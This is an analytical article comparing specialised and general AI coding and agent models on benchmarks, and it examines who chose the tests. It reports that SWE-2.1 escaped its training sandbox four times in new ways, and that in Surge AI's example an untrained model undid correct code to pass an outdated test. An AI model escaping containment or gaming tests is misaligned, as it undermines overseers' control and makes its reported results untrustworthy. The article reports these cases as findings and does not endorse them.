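FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it tests whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real project, using hidden tests and a rubric written by the project's maintainers. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. SWE-1.7 scored 12 points higher than its starting model and 0.7 points lower than GPT-5.5. The Main set has only 100 tasks, so a 0.7-point gap is too small to show which model is better.

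SWE-1.7 looked about equal to GPT-5.5 in the launch results, but it was 29 points behind on DeepSWE, a set of longer coding tasks that was not among the three launch benchmarks. The extra RL also helped on DeepSWE, by about seven points. SWE-1.7's DeepSWE score comes from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published two months later, and the other three scores come from Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026).

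Later the same month, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a general model that overtook SWE-1.7. Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* reports that K3 scored 58.2% on the larger Extended set of FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 54.6% for SWE-1.7 and 64.9% for the leader, Claude Fable 5. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 68.5% by Cognition's figures, nearly twice SWE-1.7's score.

### Starting again from a better model

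Cognition then applied an improved version of its recipe to Kimi K3 and released the result, SWE-2, in September. SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, above K3 (44.2%) but below Claude Fable 5.1 (50.9%) and GPT-6 Astra (53.3%). Cognition reports that SWE-2 cost 64% less to run than Fable 5.1 and about a quarter as much as GPT-6 Astra.

Part of that saving came from the training itself, which used the reward

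R = S − λₑC

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost, and λₑ is a penalty that depends on the reasoning effort e the user has selected. Suppose two attempts at the Django repair both pass, one costing $2 and the other $6. With a penalty of 0.05 per dollar, they earn 0.9 and 0.7, so RL favours the cheaper one, whereas a reward for success alone would treat them the same. Cognition set each penalty according to how much success an extra dollar bought from the starting model at that effort level. It trained all the levels in one run, unlike Moonshot, which built a separate teacher for each.

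SWE-2 wastes fewer steps than SWE-1.7, which users had found tended to over-explore simple tasks. SWE-1.7 typically took 48 steps before changing any code, while SWE-2 at medium effort took 18. At that setting, SWE-2 also scored higher and cost 81% less.

The near-tie with the best general models held only on some tests. SWE-2 scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the highest in Cognition's table. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 4, however, it solved 27.3% of tasks, while Fable 5.1 solved 55.8% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%.

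Something similar happened when Cognition made its own benchmark harder in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), reference solutions in the new version change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading puts more weight on requirements the agent must infer. For example, a prompt might point out a bug in one part of the code when a related part has the same bug, and a thorough agent would fix both.

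| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

SWE-2's gap to Opus 5.5 grew from under 5 points on the older version of the test to almost 22 on the new one. A likely reason is that the older version was too easy to separate the top models from those just below them. It is less likely that specialised training had taught SWE-2 the old test, because two general models, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon, lost nearly as much ground. SWE-2 also kept its lead of about six points over Kimi K3, so what it had learned carried over to the new tasks.

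### Where the specialist stands now

Cognition's latest model, SWE-2.1, also starts from Kimi K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published on 24 November, reports these scores.

| Benchmark | SWE-2.1 (%) | Kimi K3.1 (%) | GPT-6.2 Sol (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 65.8 |
| ProgramBench | 44.0 | 31.5 | 66.0 | 65.0 |
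| SWE-Atlas QA | 71.0 | 70.2 | 61.3 | 77.4 |
| SWE Marathon 1.2 | 54.9 | 38.8 | 68.8 | 73.1 |

Opus 5.5, a general model, beat SWE-2.1 on every one of these coding benchmarks. The table also favours SWE-2.1 by leaving out Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top public models from the same two companies, which appear only in a chart of score against cost.

Even so, SWE-2.1 is strong evidence that further training still helps. Its starting model, Kimi K3, scored 17.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, so Cognition's RL added more than 23 points to a model that had already been through a great deal of RL for coding. This goes against the pattern of newer starting models gaining less. However, Moonshot's update, Kimi K3.1, beats SWE-2.1 by almost ten points on Terminal-Bench 4.1. A specialised developer can therefore lose its lead in part of its field when the supplier of its starting model improves that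 model.

Starting again from a new general model is expensive, but the training recipe and environments remain useful after the old weights are replaced. Cognition reused much of SWE-1.7's training system for SWE-2, with three times as many environments.

### Smaller and cheaper specialists

Specialising is easier to justify when the competing general model is much larger. Chen and colleagues trained DR-Tulu2-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in a simulated web. In their own tests, it averaged 49.3 over ten research benchmarks, 0.9 points below Qwen3.5-397B, a general model nearly 100 times its size. The best earlier open research agent averaged 39.6. Ai2 also reports that DR-Tulu2-4B beat an agent built on Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super by more than 8 points.

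Qwen3.5-397B is a good comparison because it belongs to the same family as DR-Tulu2-4B's starting model, but it is far from the strongest general model. On BrowseComp, DR-Tulu2-4B scored 44.6%. In *Kimi K3*, Moonshot reports 91.2% for its own model, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0% for Fable 5. Kimi K3 could read 300,000 tokens before the harness compressed its history, more than twice the window in which DR-Tulu2-4B trained, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points. The small model is an inexpensive choice for questions it can answer, but it can't answer many hard ones.

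Ultramarine 1 Flash is a similar example from office work. Its developer, Paper Instruments, reports that on the company's internal test suite the model cost $0.13 per task and outscored Claude Fable 5 ($8.19) and GPT-5.6 Sol ($2.09). GPT-6 Sol ($1.26) and Claude Opus 5.5 ($6.96) scored higher, but by less than three points. Paper Instruments sells the model and wrote the tests. It also ran all four rivals at maximum reasoning effort, usually the most expensive setting, and some of them might have scored nearly as well for much less at a lower one.

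Most of that saving came from starting with a small, cheap general model, GLM-5.3 Flash, rather than from Ultramarine's specialised training. Training raised the model's average score on six office-work benchmarks by 4.1 points and cut the text it generated by 6.5%. If the trained and untrained models cost the same per token and these figures apply to the internal suite, the untrained model would have cost about 14 cents a task and scored within roughly seven points of Opus 5.5.

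Poolside's coding model, Laguna S 2.1, has 118 billion parameters and was released in the same month as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Laguna scored 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 40.4% on DeepSWE, compared with K3's 88.3% and 69.0%. It beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 64.0% and 9.0% on the same tests, but trailed it by six points on Toolathlon Verified, which involves many applications besides code. Poolside ran Laguna's tests itself and, for each rival, generally used the highest score it could find from the rival's developer or a public leaderboard. It also published the full record of every attempt behind Laguna's scores, which makes them easier to check than most.

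The narrowest specialist here is SWE-check, which only looks for bugs. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) measure it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a model misses real bugs or reports false ones. On tasks like those in its training, RL eliminated a 0.09 gap with Claude Opus 4.6. On other bug-finding tasks, RL reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.29, which is still large. Feng and colleagues argue that a small specialised model can rival the best general ones on the tasks it was trained for, at a fraction of the cost and delay. Their results support this, but the limit to trained tasks matters, because even a change in the kind of bug report or codebase may put a model like this outside its range.

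### Who chose the test?

Developers publish nearly all these comparisons to launch a product, and the choice of benchmark can matter as much as the model. One example is Cursor's Composer 2.5, the successor to a model that the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as specialised for software engineering. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 came first on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.5. On an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, it scored 63, behind GPT-5.5 (65) and Claude Opus 4.7 (67). On Cognition's FrontierCode 1.1, it scored 25.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.0%.

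Pan and colleagues say that Cognition has been refining its principles of good software engineering in both FrontierCode and its training. A model trained on those principles should do well, without any cheating, on a benchmark that scores code by them, and users who share Cognition's taste in code may well prefer it. But SWE-2.1's score on FrontierCode 2.0, more than twice Kimi K3.1's, probably overstates its general lead as a programmer. It leads by 12 to 16 points on ProgramBench and SWE Marathon, where Moonshot also reports results for its own models.

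Rankings can also change between versions of one benchmark. In June, Cognition's *Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2 Now Available in Devin Desktop and CLI* (2026) put GLM 5.2 ahead of Kimi K2.7 on FrontierCode Extended, 43.0% to 39.5%. Two weeks later, Kimi K2.7 Code led 30.1% to 24.5% on the Main set of version 1.1.

The choice of harness adds more uncertainty, because a model can score much lower in one that doesn't suit it. Most developers therefore run each rival in its maker's harness or quote the maker's own result. This is reasonable, but it means that no two columns in their tables come from the same conditions. Moonshot reports 84.6% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Poolside reports 88.0%, so Kimi K3's lead over Fable 5 is 3.7 points by the first figure and 0.3 by the second. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes trying to reproduce OpenAI's result for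 an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in three harnesses and falling slightly short in all of them. Outside databases don't always provide an independent check either. Epoch AI, for example, copies its FrontierCode results from Cognition's leaderboard.

Budgets differ as well. When SWE-2.1 attacks test software to find security holes, its success rate keeps rising for hours, by roughly the same amount each time the running time doubles. A score for such a model means little without the time limit. Cognition calculates costs from list prices, which include the seller's margin and can change suddenly, so a cheaper model doesn't always use less computation.

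The general models have also had heavy agent training. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's training particularly emphasised long, difficult tasks, so K3's lead over SWE-1.7 doesn't show that a model can do without such training. Moonshot also warns that, as a side effect, K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous.

### Does one kind of agent work help with another?

There would be little reason to train agents on a single domain if their skills carried over completely to others. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tested for such transfer by training Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with RL on long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and planning. The tasks covered 27 categories of work and included no programming, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose by 5.8 percentage points.

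Surge AI compared the model's coding attempts before and after training. The trained model read about as much of each project but repeated itself less, made smaller changes, and ran tests earlier and more often. In one task, a parser had to preserve certain line-ending characters. The untrained model got this right at first, then found an old test that required the characters to be removed and undid its own work to pass it. The trained model recognised that the test was out of date. Surge AI sees the same failing in an office task where the untrained model had to choose only second-year courses. It correctly ruled out a first-year course, then added it while fixing an overloaded term. The company thinks training taught the model to keep track of its goal and check its work, which is useful in any domain.

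The explanation is plausible, and it resembles what Raoof and colleagues saw when RL on short functions stopped their model from searching endlessly. It also serves Surge AI's commercial interests, because it implies that expensive office data is worth buying even for coding models. The published examples are all tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, so they can't show how often the reverse happened. The experiment also doesn't establish that the office content mattered. Testing that would require training another copy of the model for equally long on something else, such as maths problems, and checking whether its coding also improved.

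Agent training in one domain can also improve performance in others. Chen and colleagues trained DR-Tulu2-4B on general web search, then science, then finance, and its average score kept improving, partly because of gains on benchmarks outside those domains. Zou and colleagues trained a model on terminal tasks, which tripled its score on business software. But agent data from another domain can do harm. GLM-4.6 became worse at office-style tool use after training on a large set of planted bugs.

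Cognition widened SWE-2.1's training tasks to include science, performance engineering and cybersecurity, and attributes much of the model's progress in coding to "targeting general intelligence and long-horizon workflows". The model's FrontierCode 2.0 score rose from 24.1% to 41.3%, but Cognition also changed its training algorithm and trained for much longer, so it is unclear how much the broader tasks contributed. The broader tasks also brought unwanted abilities. The model's score on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, rose from 36.1% to 80.0%, and during training it found new ways out of its sandbox four times, after Cognition had already searched for weaknesses.

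### Are separate agent models disappearing?

Specialised and general models are getting hard to tell apart by their training data alone. SWE-2.1, a coding model, was trained partly on science, and Kimi K3, a general model, was trained heavily on code.

Moonshot had a separate coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, but Kimi K3 covers coding, office work and reasoning in one set of weights. One of Moonshot's examples suggests why a developer would want this. K3 reproduced an astrophysics result by reading more than 20 papers, writing over 3,000 lines of code, finding inconsistencies in published formulas and building an interactive page of the results. A model that could only program would have needed help reading the papers and checking the formulas. Distilling separately trained experts into one model has also made these skills easier to combine.

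OpenAI's models seem to have moved in the same direction. Cognition's preview of SWE-1.6 compared the model with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI made for programming. By July, Moonshot's coding comparisons used two general OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and "Codex" was the name of the harness they ran in. This is consistent with OpenAI having merged its coding models into its main line, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI did so, or why.

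Companies that sell agents rather than general assistants have more reason to keep a specialised model. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* says the company evaluates models on more than 100 categories of software work and tries to use the right one for each, taking price into account. Cognition offers customers general models from other companies alongside its own. Its security product uses SWE-2.1 Cyber for normal scans and more powerful general models, such as Claude Mythos, for deep scans.
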